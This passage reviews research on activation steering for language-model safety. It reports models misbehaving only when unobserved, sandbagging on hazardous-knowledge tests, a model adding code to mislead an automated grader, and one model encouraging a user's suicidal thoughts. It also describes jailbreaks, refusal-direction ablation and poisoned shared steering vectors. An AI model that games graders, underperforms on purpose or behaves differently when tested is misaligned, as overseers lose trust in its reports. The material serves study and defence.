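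This map of traits is useful for judging a model even if nobody steers it. Zeng and colleagues asked a psychologist who had not seen the results which of 17 traits were desirable in a clinician. Six of the seven desirable traits were natural in both models, and so were none of the ten undesirable ones, such as reassuring patients too early and overstepping personal boundaries. The "natural" labels are only a rough guide because gpt-oss-20b scored all the answers, including its own.

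Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a single direction that covers many traits. They had three open-weight models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and subtracted each model's average activation for these characters from its average when answering as an ordinary assistant. During some conversations, activations moved away from the assistant end of this axis, which they call persona drift. Coding and writing tasks caused little drift, but therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI caused much more, even though the simulated users were not trying to break the model's safeguards. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

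Lu and colleagues corrected drift with activation capping, which changes an activation only when its component along the axis falls below a set limit. If the axis is (0, 1) and the limit is 1, capping turns (2, −1) into (2, 1) and leaves (2, 3) unchanged. They set the limit near the ordinary assistant's average position along the axis and applied it in several neighbouring layers.

They then tried capping against jailbreaks that ask the model to play a harmful character. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, while the same questions without a jailbreak got harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A large share of the attacks still worked. The researchers chose the layers and limit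 that did best on these tests, so the result probably somewhat overstates the reduction.

Each language may also need its own limit. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that limits set with English text do not carry over to other languages in Qwen3-32B. When a language's ordinary activations fall below the English limit, capping changes normal answers.

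### Steering during training

A company that fine-tunes a model can use a persona vector to keep the model from developing an unwanted trait, a method researchers call preventative steering. The company adds the vector for that trait during training and removes it afterward. If the training examples contain a lot of flattery, the vector already supplies some of it, so the weights need to change less to produce the rest. The finished model should then flatter less than it would have otherwise.

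*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) tests the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learning 1,000 recent facts. Training a model on unfamiliar facts can also make it more likely to invent facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93% but increased hallucination. Steering during training, just strongly enough to bring hallucination back to its original level, gave 79% accuracy on the new facts. Steering the finished model as it ran, to the same hallucination level, gave only 37% and also reduced the model's general knowledge.

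Preventative steering worked less well in a later study whose training examples strongly encouraged the unwanted trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Without steering, the trait scores reached 89% to 100%. The strongest preventative steering reduced sycophancy to between 28% and 76%, but hallucination only to between 70% and 95%. Tang and colleagues steered a single layer while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may account for part of the difference. Steering barely affected the models' general knowledge, but it changed how readily they refused harmful requests, mostly for the better. *VSPO* (2026) builds steering into reinforcement learning, so that a wanted behaviour persists in the weights after the vector is removed.

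### Checking whether good behaviour depends on being tested

A model may behave better when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use, which would make a good result weak evidence of safety. Evaluators can check for this by steering the model against directions associated with recognising tests and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

The AI company Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes 100 artificial scenarios in which the model could misbehave. In one, it could delete evidence of its own misconduct before an inspection. More than 80% of the time, the unsteered model said that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Anthropic then steered against 14 vectors related to tests, fiction and suspicious content, one at a time. Each made the model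 mention testing less often. With most of the vectors, the rate of misbehaviour stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8% to 9%.

Strong steering of any kind can damage a model's reasoning, so Anthropic repeated the experiment with ten random vectors. These produced no misbehaviour, which suggests that the content of the other vectors mattered. Even the highest misbehaviour rate under steering was below the 11% that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, showed without steering. In a separate set of financial-crime scenarios, the steered model never misbehaved. The results indicate that some of the good behaviour depended on recognising tests, but most of it did not.

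A vector for "this is a test" might also carry some information about ethical behaviour, and removing that information could itself cause misconduct. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the text used to compute the vectors didn't mention good or bad conduct, but it couldn't rule it out. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model they have deliberately trained to behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add a harmless kind of label to its code only when it was being tested. Adding a steering vector made the model act in tests as it would in ordinary use. This is good evidence that the technique can work, though a habit that researchers planted may be easier to remove than one that arose on its own.

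Anthropic used the method again on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to that model's system card (2026). It steered the model against vectors for noticing tests, noticing monitoring and behaving differently when observed. For controls, it used vectors from pairs of sentences about subjects such as trains arriving and leaving. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The steered model still behaved better than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

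*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered how aware reasoning models were of being tested and found that this could make them either more or less willing to answer harmful requests. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a test-aware model always looks safer than it is.

Auditors can also use steering to look for hidden abilities. A research poster, *Probing and steering evaluation awareness*, describes a model that answered 15.6% of questions correctly on a test of hazardous knowledge while sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, though its true score was 58.6%. Steering against a feature linked to misrepresenting one's abilities raised the score to 26.2%, which closed about a quarter of the gap. An auditor who relied on steering alone would have seen that something was wrong but would have badly underestimated the model's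 knowledge.

### Reading a direction to monitor a model

A direction that changes a behaviour when added to a model's activations can often help detect that behaviour too. The simplest detector is a linear probe, which takes the dot product of the activation with a direction and flags the behaviour if the result passes a threshold. This adds little compute because the model computes its activations anyway. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness detector also reads activations in roughly this way.

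The poster on evaluation awareness gives error rates for a probe that detects whether a prompt looks like a test. On a data set not used to train it, the probe ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one about 82% of the time. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 69% of test prompts and 14% of ordinary ones. It also classified 78% of the prompts in a well-known set of deception tests as test-like, so those tests may reveal little about how a model behaves when it does not detect a test.

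Error rates like these are a problem when the probe's target is rare. Suppose it occurs in 100 out of 10,000 prompts. The probe would catch 69 of them but raise 1,386 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 20 would be correct. The probe could still be useful for selecting conversations for a slower, more careful check.

The Assistant Axis could serve as a similar filter. Lu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B play a character in the first turn of a conversation, then asked it a harmful question in the second. The first answer's position on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers that followed. Answers near the assistant end rarely preceded harmful ones. Answers far from it were harder to interpret, because an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon was much more likely to give a harmful answer.

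Directions can be better for steering than for prediction. The features that Anthropic used to change Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour only weakly predicted when an earlier version of the model would misbehave without steering. Steering changes one feature by a large amount, whereas in normal use that feature varies less and many others also affect behaviour.

Even so, activations can contain information that the model's text leaves out. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model had used a macro (a small automation script) despite instructions not to, and had added an unused line to its code declaring that it had not. A tool that translates activations into plain language described this line as an attempt to mislead an automatic grader, while the model's written reasoning never mentioned grading. This tool is more complex than a linear probe, and Anthropic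 did not test whether the hidden signal caused the behaviour.

### How reliable is steering outside the original experiment?

Researchers often choose the steering strength that works best on one kind of prompt and then report results on similar prompts. But a company needs a setting that keeps working when users phrase things differently. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by fixing one strength for each steering method. To pass at that strength, the method must control the behaviour, preserve the model's general ability and keep working when prompts change. The changes include new role instructions, reworded templates and questions in an encoded format.

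For refusal, Ding and colleagues report full results for two methods on four models. All eight combinations failed the control gate, and only one passed the gate for changed prompts. One method preserved general ability in all four models, while the other preserved it in none.

Steering could change a model's behavior and still fail the control gate, because the gate also required a high enough final score and consistent results across questions. In the smaller of the two Llama 2 models, the two methods raised the rate of choosing the refusing answer from 66% without steering to 78% and 82%. Two other methods made the same model worse on questions about hallucination, lowering its score from 58% to 28%. The size of these changes is more informative than the pass or fail verdicts, which depend on where the researchers set the thresholds.

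Changing the prompts had mixed effects. With one of the two methods, a new role instruction raised the average probability of the refusing answer in the larger Llama 2 model from 0.75 to 0.86, while encoding the questions lowered it to 0.48. That drop may reflect the model's limits more than a failure of steering, because a small model from 2023 may not understand encoded text, and the robustness score doesn't compare the steered model with an unsteered one on the same questions. All the questions were also multiple choice, which is quite different from writing a free answer. Still, the benchmark gives good reason to doubt a steering result from a single kind of prompt.

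Part of the problem may be the steering formula itself. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu et al., 2025) shows that common steering methods behave like a heater whose output depends only on how far the room is below the target temperature. The room settles slightly below the target, because at the target the heater would produce no heat while the room kept losing it. Similarly, steering reduces the gap between the actual and desired activations but doesn't fully close it if other parts of the model keep counteracting the steering. Adding a term that accumulates the gap over successive layers brought the remaining gap close to zero in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters.

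Pinto (2026) points out in *Present but Rescaled* that researchers set steering strengths almost entirely in single exchanges with a chatbot, while companies increasingly run models as agents that use tools over many steps. As the title indicates, steering still affects agents, but by a different amount, so a strength that suits a chatbot may be wrong for an agent built on the same model.

These findings qualify the favourable ratings from Ostermann and colleagues, who rate steering with a difference in means as reliable and specific, with mixed evidence on whether it generalises to new situations. They give prompting mixed ratings for both reliability and specificity, and rate fine-tuning as reliable but able to cause unintended changes in behaviour. The studies behind these ratings used standard conditions, which Ding and colleagues varied. However, Ding and colleagues did not run the same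 tests on prompting or fine-tuning, so steering may be fragile without being worse than the alternatives. For now, it seems best suited to corrections that an operator can test in the setting where the model will run and switch off if they fail.

### Which of these uses need public weights?

All these safety uses require access to the model's activations, and preventative steering also requires control over its training, but none strictly requires open weights. A company that keeps its weights private can add refusal, cap activations, steer during training and run probes on its own servers. Anthropic's audits show that a developer can also steer a closed model to test it.

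Public weights matter because they give this access to people outside the developer. Zeng and colleagues could examine gpt-oss-20b without asking OpenAI, while outsiders need the developer's permission to steer or probe a closed model. Much of the research also depends on open weights. Sheng and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues all ran their experiments on models that other organisations had released, as did Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic.

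Another drawback of private control is that users cannot see it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter requests and steer the model, without telling the user, to avoid helping develop frontier AI models. According to a LessWrong commentary, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company changed this within 48 hours after heavy criticism, and users now see when a weaker model takes over. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models described the first version of these safeguards, according to the card's changelog. The public knew about the hidden steering only because Anthropic had disclosed it. Open weights solve this problem for people who run the model themselves, but users of another company's hosted copy have no better way of knowing whether that company steers it.

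## Can steering for a harmless purpose weaken refusal?

Steering a model for a purpose unrelated to safety can make it answer more harmful requests. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, steered three open-weight chat models to write their answers in JSON, a format that other software can read. In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, steering raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74% and the attack success rate on 400 harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%.

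A second vector was meant to reduce needless refusals. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, it lowered refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0% but raised attack success from 2% to 38.5%. This is less surprising than the JSON vector's result, because the researchers computed the second vector by contrasting refusals with compliant answers, so it was likely to work against refusal in general. The JSON vector came from comparing requests with and without a formatting instruction, a difference with no obvious connection to refusal.

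### How a vector for one trait can push against refusal

The usual explanation is geometric. Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Steering an activation h with a vector v at strength a changes the component along r as follows:

r·h' = r·h + a(r·v)

If v also has length 1, r·v is the cosine similarity between the two directions. Adding a vector perpendicular to r leaves the refusal component unchanged, while adding one that points partly against r lowers it. With a cosine of −0.3 and a strength of 4, the refusal component falls by 1.2.

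Suppose each activation has two numbers, r is (1, 0), and v is roughly (−0.3, 0.95). Steering (3, 1) along v at strength 4 gives (1.8, 4.8). Most of the change is in the second number, which represents the trait the company wants, so the steering works. But it also lowers the first number, the component along r, by 1.2, and the company won't notice this side effect if it looks only at the trait.

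This loss changes the model's behaviour only if the request was already close to being answered. Say the model refuses whenever the first number is above 2.5. A blunt harmful request that starts at 5 drops to 3.8, and the model still refuses. A jailbreak that disguises the same request might start at 3, drop to 1.8 and get an answer. A steered model can therefore pass a test of blunt requests and still be much easier to attack.

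Xiong and colleagues also found that steering changed the models' predictions most in the first few tokens of a response. Refusals usually begin with an apology, and a model tends to continue a response the way it began, so opening with a JSON bracket makes a refusal less likely. This is compatible with the geometric explanation, since a weaker refusal signal would make the apology less likely.

### How well overlap predicts the damage

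Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested the geometric explanation on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They computed vectors for nine traits not explicitly tied to refusal, including sycophancy, openness, a survival instinct and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They steered each model towards and away from each trait while it responded to 100 harmful requests, either unchanged or combined with one of two simple jailbreaks.

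Steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50. Averaged over all vectors and strengths, attack success moved by only 2 to 4 points on the unchanged requests and by 1 to 21 points with a jailbreak, depending on the model. Scores on two tests of general knowledge mostly changed by less than 5 points, so a company that checked only for lost ability would probably have missed the increases in attack success.

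A trait's name did not reliably predict its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models easier to attack, as one might expect. But steering towards either coordination with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder to attack. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

Overlap with the refusal direction predicted changes in attack success much better. For each model, Li and colleagues compared every vector's cosine similarity to r with the change in attack success as they moved from strong negative to strong positive steering. With one of the jailbreaks, overlap explained 85% to 91% of the variance in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. That exception is only weak evidence against the explanation, because steering changed this model's attack success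 by an average of just 1.4 points with that jailbreak, which left hardly any variation to explain. In the same model, overlap explained 66% of the variance on unchanged requests and 88% with the other jailbreak.

However, each of these regressions uses only nine vectors, so a measured figure of 87% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 50% to 97%. The researchers also gave most prominence to the jailbreak with the clearest effect. On unchanged requests, the figure fell to 61% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The relationship is probably real, since it appears in several models and under all three conditions, but it is too uncertain to predict exactly how much damage a particular vector will do.

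The same overlap also had about 50% more effect in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the 7-billion one. Li and colleagues take this to mean that larger models are more sensitive. Part of the difference may instead come from longer steering vectors, which models with larger activations tend to produce and which shift the activations more at the same setting.

### Safe on blunt requests, weaker against jailbreaks

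Many companies would want to steer models to answer harmless questions that only sound harmful, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, did this with four models. They tried five ways of computing the steering, each designed to preserve refusals of requests that really are harmful. A separate model then scored the safety of the answers to harmful requests, and to the same requests with 25 different jailbreaks placed in front of them.

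The table gives scores out of 100 and changes in points, with the range across the five methods.

| Model | Harmless-sounding questions answered: change | Safety on blunt requests: unsteered | Change | Safety with jailbreaks: unsteered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4 to +10 | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4 to +10 | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +16 to +32 | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 |
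| Gemma-2-2B | +9 to +18 | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 |

On blunt requests, most methods reduced safety little or not at all. With jailbreaks, safety fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. One of the five methods makes its steering direction perpendicular to the direction for proper refusals, but safety against jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points.

This may be because, in the Qwen model, harmful requests with a jailbreak in front of them had activations close to those of harmless requests, much like the request that started at 3 in the example above. Steering that makes the model more likely to answer harmless-sounding questions also affects these disguised requests. Goyal and Daumé III found a similar effect outside refusal, where steering models to rely on a supplied text over their own memory also made them easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

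Xiong and colleagues saw the same weakness with their vectors. One automated jailbreak method succeeded 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama 2 model, 89% when they steered the model towards JSON output, and 95% when they steered it towards compliance. The attacker in these tests could only send prompts and read the replies, so a company that steers a model on its own servers is exposed too.

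### Random vectors and learned features

If steering weakened refusal only by overlapping with the refusal direction r, a random vector should barely weaken it. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, the cosine similarity between a random direction and r is typically about 0.016 in magnitude, so adding a random vector as long as the activation itself would shift the refusal component by less than 2% of that length.

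Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, found that steering with random vectors weakens refusal. They tested 1,000 random vectors on 100 harmful requests, none of which the models answered without steering. With steering, Llama 3.1 8B answered 4.6% of the requests on average, and Qwen2.5 7B answered 3.8%. Llama's rate ranged from 0.1% for sexual content to 13% for fraud. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, because the paper's current version summarises the overall range as 1% to 13%, while the first version gave 2% to 27%.

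The models had not simply broken down. At the strength used for these tests, the Llama model lost less than one point on a broad knowledge test. The judge also counted incoherent answers as safe, so they could not have raised the number of answers judged unsafe.

Korznikov and colleagues also steered the Llama model with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder. People often steer with these features because each is supposed to represent one recognisable concept. They did about as much damage as random vectors, again 4.6% on average. Of the 1,000 features, 817 made the model answer at least one of the 100 requests. The most damaging ones represented harmless concepts such as brand identity or giving a list of options. A feature that stopped the model from refusing one request often failed on others, so a company could not make the technique safe by listing features to avoid.

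The harmful features had almost no overlap with the refusal direction, whereas the vectors Li and colleagues built from contrasting answers often did overlap with it. These findings are compatible, because steering can weaken refusal in more than one way. A vector may act on one of the other refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, or any large change to the activations may disturb the computation that leads to a refusal. The second explanation fits the random vectors better, because a random direction is unlikely to overlap much with any given small set of directions. Overlap seems to account for the large and consistent shifts, while almost any strong vector carries a small risk of weakening refusal on each request.

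### Steering towards one narrow bad behaviour

Researchers discovered in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering can have the same effect without changing any weights. They computed vectors from how insecure-code training changes a model's activations, then added these vectors to the original model's activations.

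The steered models also answered harmful requests unrelated to code. On one set of 313 requests, a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters gave coherent harmful answers to none before steering and 23% with steering. The version that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code did so for 20%. Across six models, the steered versions gave harmful answers to between 11% and 58% of the requests, and each did so more often than its fine-tuned counterpart. On a second set of 300 requests, the range was 15% to 62%. These figures are rough, since another test of the 27-billion-parameter model with the same steering strength and layers gave 34% instead of 23%.

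The effect depended heavily on the training examples. A vector from training on secure code produced no harmful answers on either set, while vectors from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports did. The model fine-tuned on secure code nevertheless gave harmful answers to 10% and 15% of the requests, so the average shift in activations evidently does not capture everything that fine-tuning changes.

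In a test of different steering strengths, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% with weak steering to 37% with moderate steering, then fell to zero with the strongest, where the model produced almost nothing but gibberish. A low attack success rate under strong steering can therefore mean that the model no longer works, so evaluators need to check whether its answers still make sense.

"Emergent misalignment" may be too broad a name for what Cao and colleagues measured. The original research on emergent misalignment found that models gave malicious answers to ordinary questions, sometimes while still refusing harmful requests. Both of Cao and colleagues' test sets consist of harmful requests, so the results mainly show that refusal failed across many subjects. They are weak evidence that a steered model would produce harmful ideas unprompted in an innocent conversation. Cao and colleagues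 cite an earlier study that did find this, using vectors that steered a model towards vulnerable code. They also note that Korznikov and colleagues found little carry-over between subjects, and suggest that the difference comes from how each group built its vectors.

### When somebody else supplies the vector

*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) studies a deliberate attack, whereas all the damage described so far was accidental or came from researchers' own experiments. People already share steering vectors, and the text examples used to compute them, much as they share models. A developer might download a set of examples advertised as making a model answer in Spanish. The paper shows that an attacker can prepare such a set so that the resulting vector works as advertised but also suppresses refusal.

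The researchers tested four advertised behaviours on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion: answering in Spanish, answering in French, writing in lowercase and using bold text. With the poisoned vectors, attacks succeeded 20% to 55% of the time, which was 19 to 51 percentage points more than with unpoisoned vectors for the same behaviours. The rate of the advertised behaviour changed by at most 11 points, and in some cases it rose.

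The obvious checks would not catch this attack. A developer who recomputes the vector from the supplied texts will get the same vector, because the texts themselves are poisoned. Reading the texts does not help much either. An AI model instructed to look for harmful or manipulated entries flagged only 17 of 960 poisoned texts, although it flagged all 128 openly harmful prompts in a control test. Trying the vector on ordinary questions would only confirm that it has the advertised effect. Aidakhmetov and colleagues conclude that users should test a shared vector on harmful requests before relying on it.

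In this attack, the victim is a company that wants its model to refuse, and the attacker never accesses the company's computers. The usual worry about open weights is instead that an attacker will remove the safeguards from their own copy of a model. This attack does require the target model's weights to prepare the data, so publishing them makes it possible. So far it has been demonstrated only in the laboratory, on two small models. With Gemma, even the untampered vector for lowercase writing worked only 14% of the time, so a careful user would probably have rejected that vector anyway.

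### Removing the harmful part of a vector

The geometric explanation suggests a simple repair, which is to remove the refusal component from the steering vector before using it:

v' = v − r(r·v)

In the earlier example, this turns (−0.3, 0.95) into (0, 0.95). Steering (3, 1) at strength 4 now gives (3, 4.8), so the trait component rises as much as before and the refusal component stays at 3. This is the same operation as directional ablation, but applied to the steering vector instead of the model's activations.

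Aidakhmetov and colleagues found that this removed, on average, about 82% of the gap in attack success between the poisoned and honest vectors. It changed the advertised behaviour by at most 9 points and hardly affected most honest vectors. They also considered an attacker who knows that users will reject any vector with too much overlap. Keeping the overlap below such a limit reduced the attacker's gain to 9% or less of its original size, though the researchers tested this on only one of the eight combinations.

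The repair helped much less with ordinary trait vectors. Li and colleagues found that it reduced the average disturbance in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with one of the jailbreaks, the disturbance fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

Overlap with r can predict the damage without being its main cause, even if it explains at least 85% of the variance in most of the models. A vector that opposes r may also tend to oppose other directions involved in refusal, and removing r from the vector leaves that opposition in place. Li and colleagues also point out that later layers can transform what remains of the vector so that it weakens refusal again. The poisoned vectors are a special case because the attacker had aimed them at r itself, so removing r took away most of what the attacker had added.

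Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore use optimisation to find the harmful component instead of assuming that it lies along r. They search for a direction whose removal from the steering vector leaves the model at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as it was without steering. Removing this direction must also keep the intended effect close to the original and not add refusals of harmless requests.

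The main tests used vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table gives attack success rates in percent. The mean covers all three traits under seven conditions, six of them jailbreaks, and the worst case is the highest rate for any single combination of trait and condition.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B: mean | Worst | Qwen2.5-14B: mean | Worst | Llama-3.1-8B: mean | Worst |
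|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5 | 43.5 | 9.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Steered | 35.0 | 63.5 | 26.8 | 59.5 | 12.5 | 51.2 |
| Steered, refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 61.4 | 18.8 | 35.9 | 10.8 | 51.4 |
| Steered, learned direction removed | 15.7 | 29.5 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 |

Removing the refusal direction closed 13%, 45% and 15% of the gap between the steered and unsteered means in the three models, well below the 82% in the poisoning study. Removing the learned direction closed more than 90% of the gap in the Llama model and brought both Qwen models below their unsteered rates. Removing this direction also worked against three kinds of jailbreak that the researchers had not used in the optimisation.

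The repaired vectors kept most of their intended effect, with an average of 105% of the original effect in the smaller Qwen model, 88% in the larger one and 113% in the Llama model. On a difficult set of harmless questions that sound harmful, refusals rose by at most about 4 points compared with the original steering. Both constraints on the search were necessary. In a test with the Llama model, dropping the limit on false refusals raised the refusal rate on harmless requests to 13 points above that of the unsteered model, and dropping both constraints raised it to 50 points above.

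Removing one direction is enough even when refusal involves several, because a single steering vector can only push in one direction. Suppose refusal depends on the first two of three numbers, and the steering vector is (−0.3, −0.2, 0.93). The harmful part, (−0.3, −0.2, 0), is itself one direction, so removing it sets both numbers to zero. This direction is hard to find because it differs from vector to vector and need not match r. When Li and Kasneci removed two directions instead of one from a particular vector, attack success fell slightly further, but the intended effect dropped by more than half.

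The results below the unsteered rate suggest that the method does more than remove the harmful part of the vector. Its objective rewards extra refusal of harmful requests, so the repaired vector may be adding some. Extra refusal is welcome in a deployed model, but it weakens the evidence that the harmful and useful parts of the original vector were fully separate. The main tests covered only the three most steerable traits, though Li and Kasneci also tried the method on three others, including sycophancy. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters.

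Xiong and colleagues tried the simpler approach of including harmful prompts in the data used to compute the vector, and early results were better than with plain compliance steering. They still recommend testing the steered model itself, including with jailbreaks, and retesting after any change to the vector, its strength or the layers where it applies.

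## Can refusal be made harder to remove as a direction?

A developer can train a model to keep refusing after someone removes its usual refusal direction. In the most successful experiments, this training cut the attack success rate of directional ablation from about 90% to less than 1%. How easily refusal can be removed therefore depends partly on how developers train the model. But one of the best-known defences performed poorly when other researchers retested it, and few tests have covered attackers who adapt to the defence.

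### Refusals that all begin the same way

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) links the refusal direction to the first words of the refusals a model learns from. These refusals often open with the same phrase, such as "I'm sorry". Training makes the correct next token more likely by moving the model's activation towards a vector associated with that token. If every refusal starts with the same token, every harmful request moves activations in roughly the same direction.

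Stable rank measures how concentrated such changes are. It is the total squared length of the changes divided by the part along the strongest direction. Suppose four harmful requests each shift an activation by (3, 0). The total is 36, all along one direction, so the stable rank is 1. If two requests shift it by (3, 0) and two by (0, 3), the total is still 36, but no direction accounts for more than 18, so the stable rank is 2.

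When the stable rank is higher, more of the shift remains after ablation. In the first case, removing the average direction removes the whole shift. In the second, the average shift is (1.5, 1.5), and removing that direction from (3, 0) leaves (1.5, −1.5), which has half the original squared length. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model can use what remains to refuse.

Labunets ran the experiments on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. For 60 harmful requests, the differences from the average harmless activation had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. Labunets then fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, stopping each run once the model refused about 60% of them. The refusals in each run used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. More varied openings raised the stable rank, and ablation then removed less of the refusal. Labunets plots this effect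 but doesn't state its size. In a related test on the unmodified model, ablation was only slightly less effective at reducing refusal for groups of requests with a higher stable rank.

The experiment is good evidence that training data can shape the refusal direction, at least in one small model, but much weaker evidence that this works as a defence. Labunets removed only one direction at a time, and an attacker could try removing several when the stable rank is 2 or 3. Labunets also considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence on their own.

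### Training a model to refuse without the direction

A more direct approach is to remove the refusal direction during training and reward the model for refusing anyway. The model then has to learn some other way to refuse. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) removed the direction from the activations for some of the harmful requests, but not for harmless ones. They recomputed the direction every four training steps because it changes as the weights change.

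Xie, Zhang and colleagues call their version DeepRefusal in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025). They computed one direction before training, kept it fixed, and removed it at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. They also trained the model to return to refusing after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Training took about 45 minutes on a single graphics processor.

The table gives attack success rates, in percent, under directional ablation. "Ordinary refusal training" means further training on the same refusals without removing the direction.

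| Defence | Model | Undefended | Ordinary refusal training | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal feature adversarial training | Llama-3-8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| | Mistral-7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| | Gemma-7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |
| DeepRefusal | Llama-3-8B | 92.5 | 83.5 | 0.2 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 90.4 | 73.3 | 36.9 |
| | Gemma-7B | 78.9 | 77.5 | 0.0 |

The two studies used different requests, judges and forms of ablation, so their figures cannot be compared. Within each study, the defence did much better than ordinary refusal training. Young's review of such defences quotes DeepRefusal's headline result, a reduction in attack success of about 95%. That figure covers several kinds of attack and does not show that ablation still worked on Llama 2 more than a third of the time.

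Refusal feature adversarial training only slightly reduced ordinary performance. On a conversation test scored out of 10, the Llama model fell from 7.24 to 6.98, and its knowledge score fell by less than a point. The Mistral model answered 88% of harmless questions that sound harmful, down from 92%, but ordinary refusal training had the same effect. DeepRefusal reduced performance more. Its Llama 3 model fell from 6.89 to 5.94 on the conversation test and lost 3 points on school mathematics. It also refused about 29% of harmless-sounding questions, compared with 20% after the same training without ablation.

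DeepRefusal also depends heavily on how often training removes the direction. When Xie and colleagues removed it with a probability of 0.3, ablation succeeded 73.5% of the time on Llama 3. At 0.5 it succeeded 3.3% of the time in that set of runs, and at 0.7 it never succeeded, but the model refused 40.5% of the harmless-sounding questions. When they recomputed the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues had done, ablation succeeded 75.8% of the time. This conflicts with the good results Yu and colleagues reported and suggests that small details of the training matter a lot.

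A model that survives ablation does not necessarily spread refusal over many directions. Young cites a study of one 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer but left it low-dimensional. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a training method intended to create more directions. Each round removes all the refusal directions found so far, so that the model has to develop another that can trigger refusal by itself. *Abliteration-resistant tuning*, a related method from *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), simulates the attacker's edit during training.

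### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three models to respond to harmful requests with a neutral overview of the subject, then a clear refusal, then an ethical explanation. They reasoned that short, uniform refusals leave a concentrated signal in the activations, while longer ones should spread it out. This fits Labunets's account, because each overview begins with the subject of the request, so the openings vary.

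Ablation reduced the refusal rate of the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 100% to 21%, but the extended-refusal version still refused 93% of the time. The extended-refusal versions of two small Qwen2.5 models had refusal rates of 91% and 97% after ablation, compared with 15% and 14% for the ordinary versions. Before any attack, extended-refusal training lowered scores on a broad knowledge test by 0.6 to 1.3 points. It also makes refusals longer, which some users will find tiresome.

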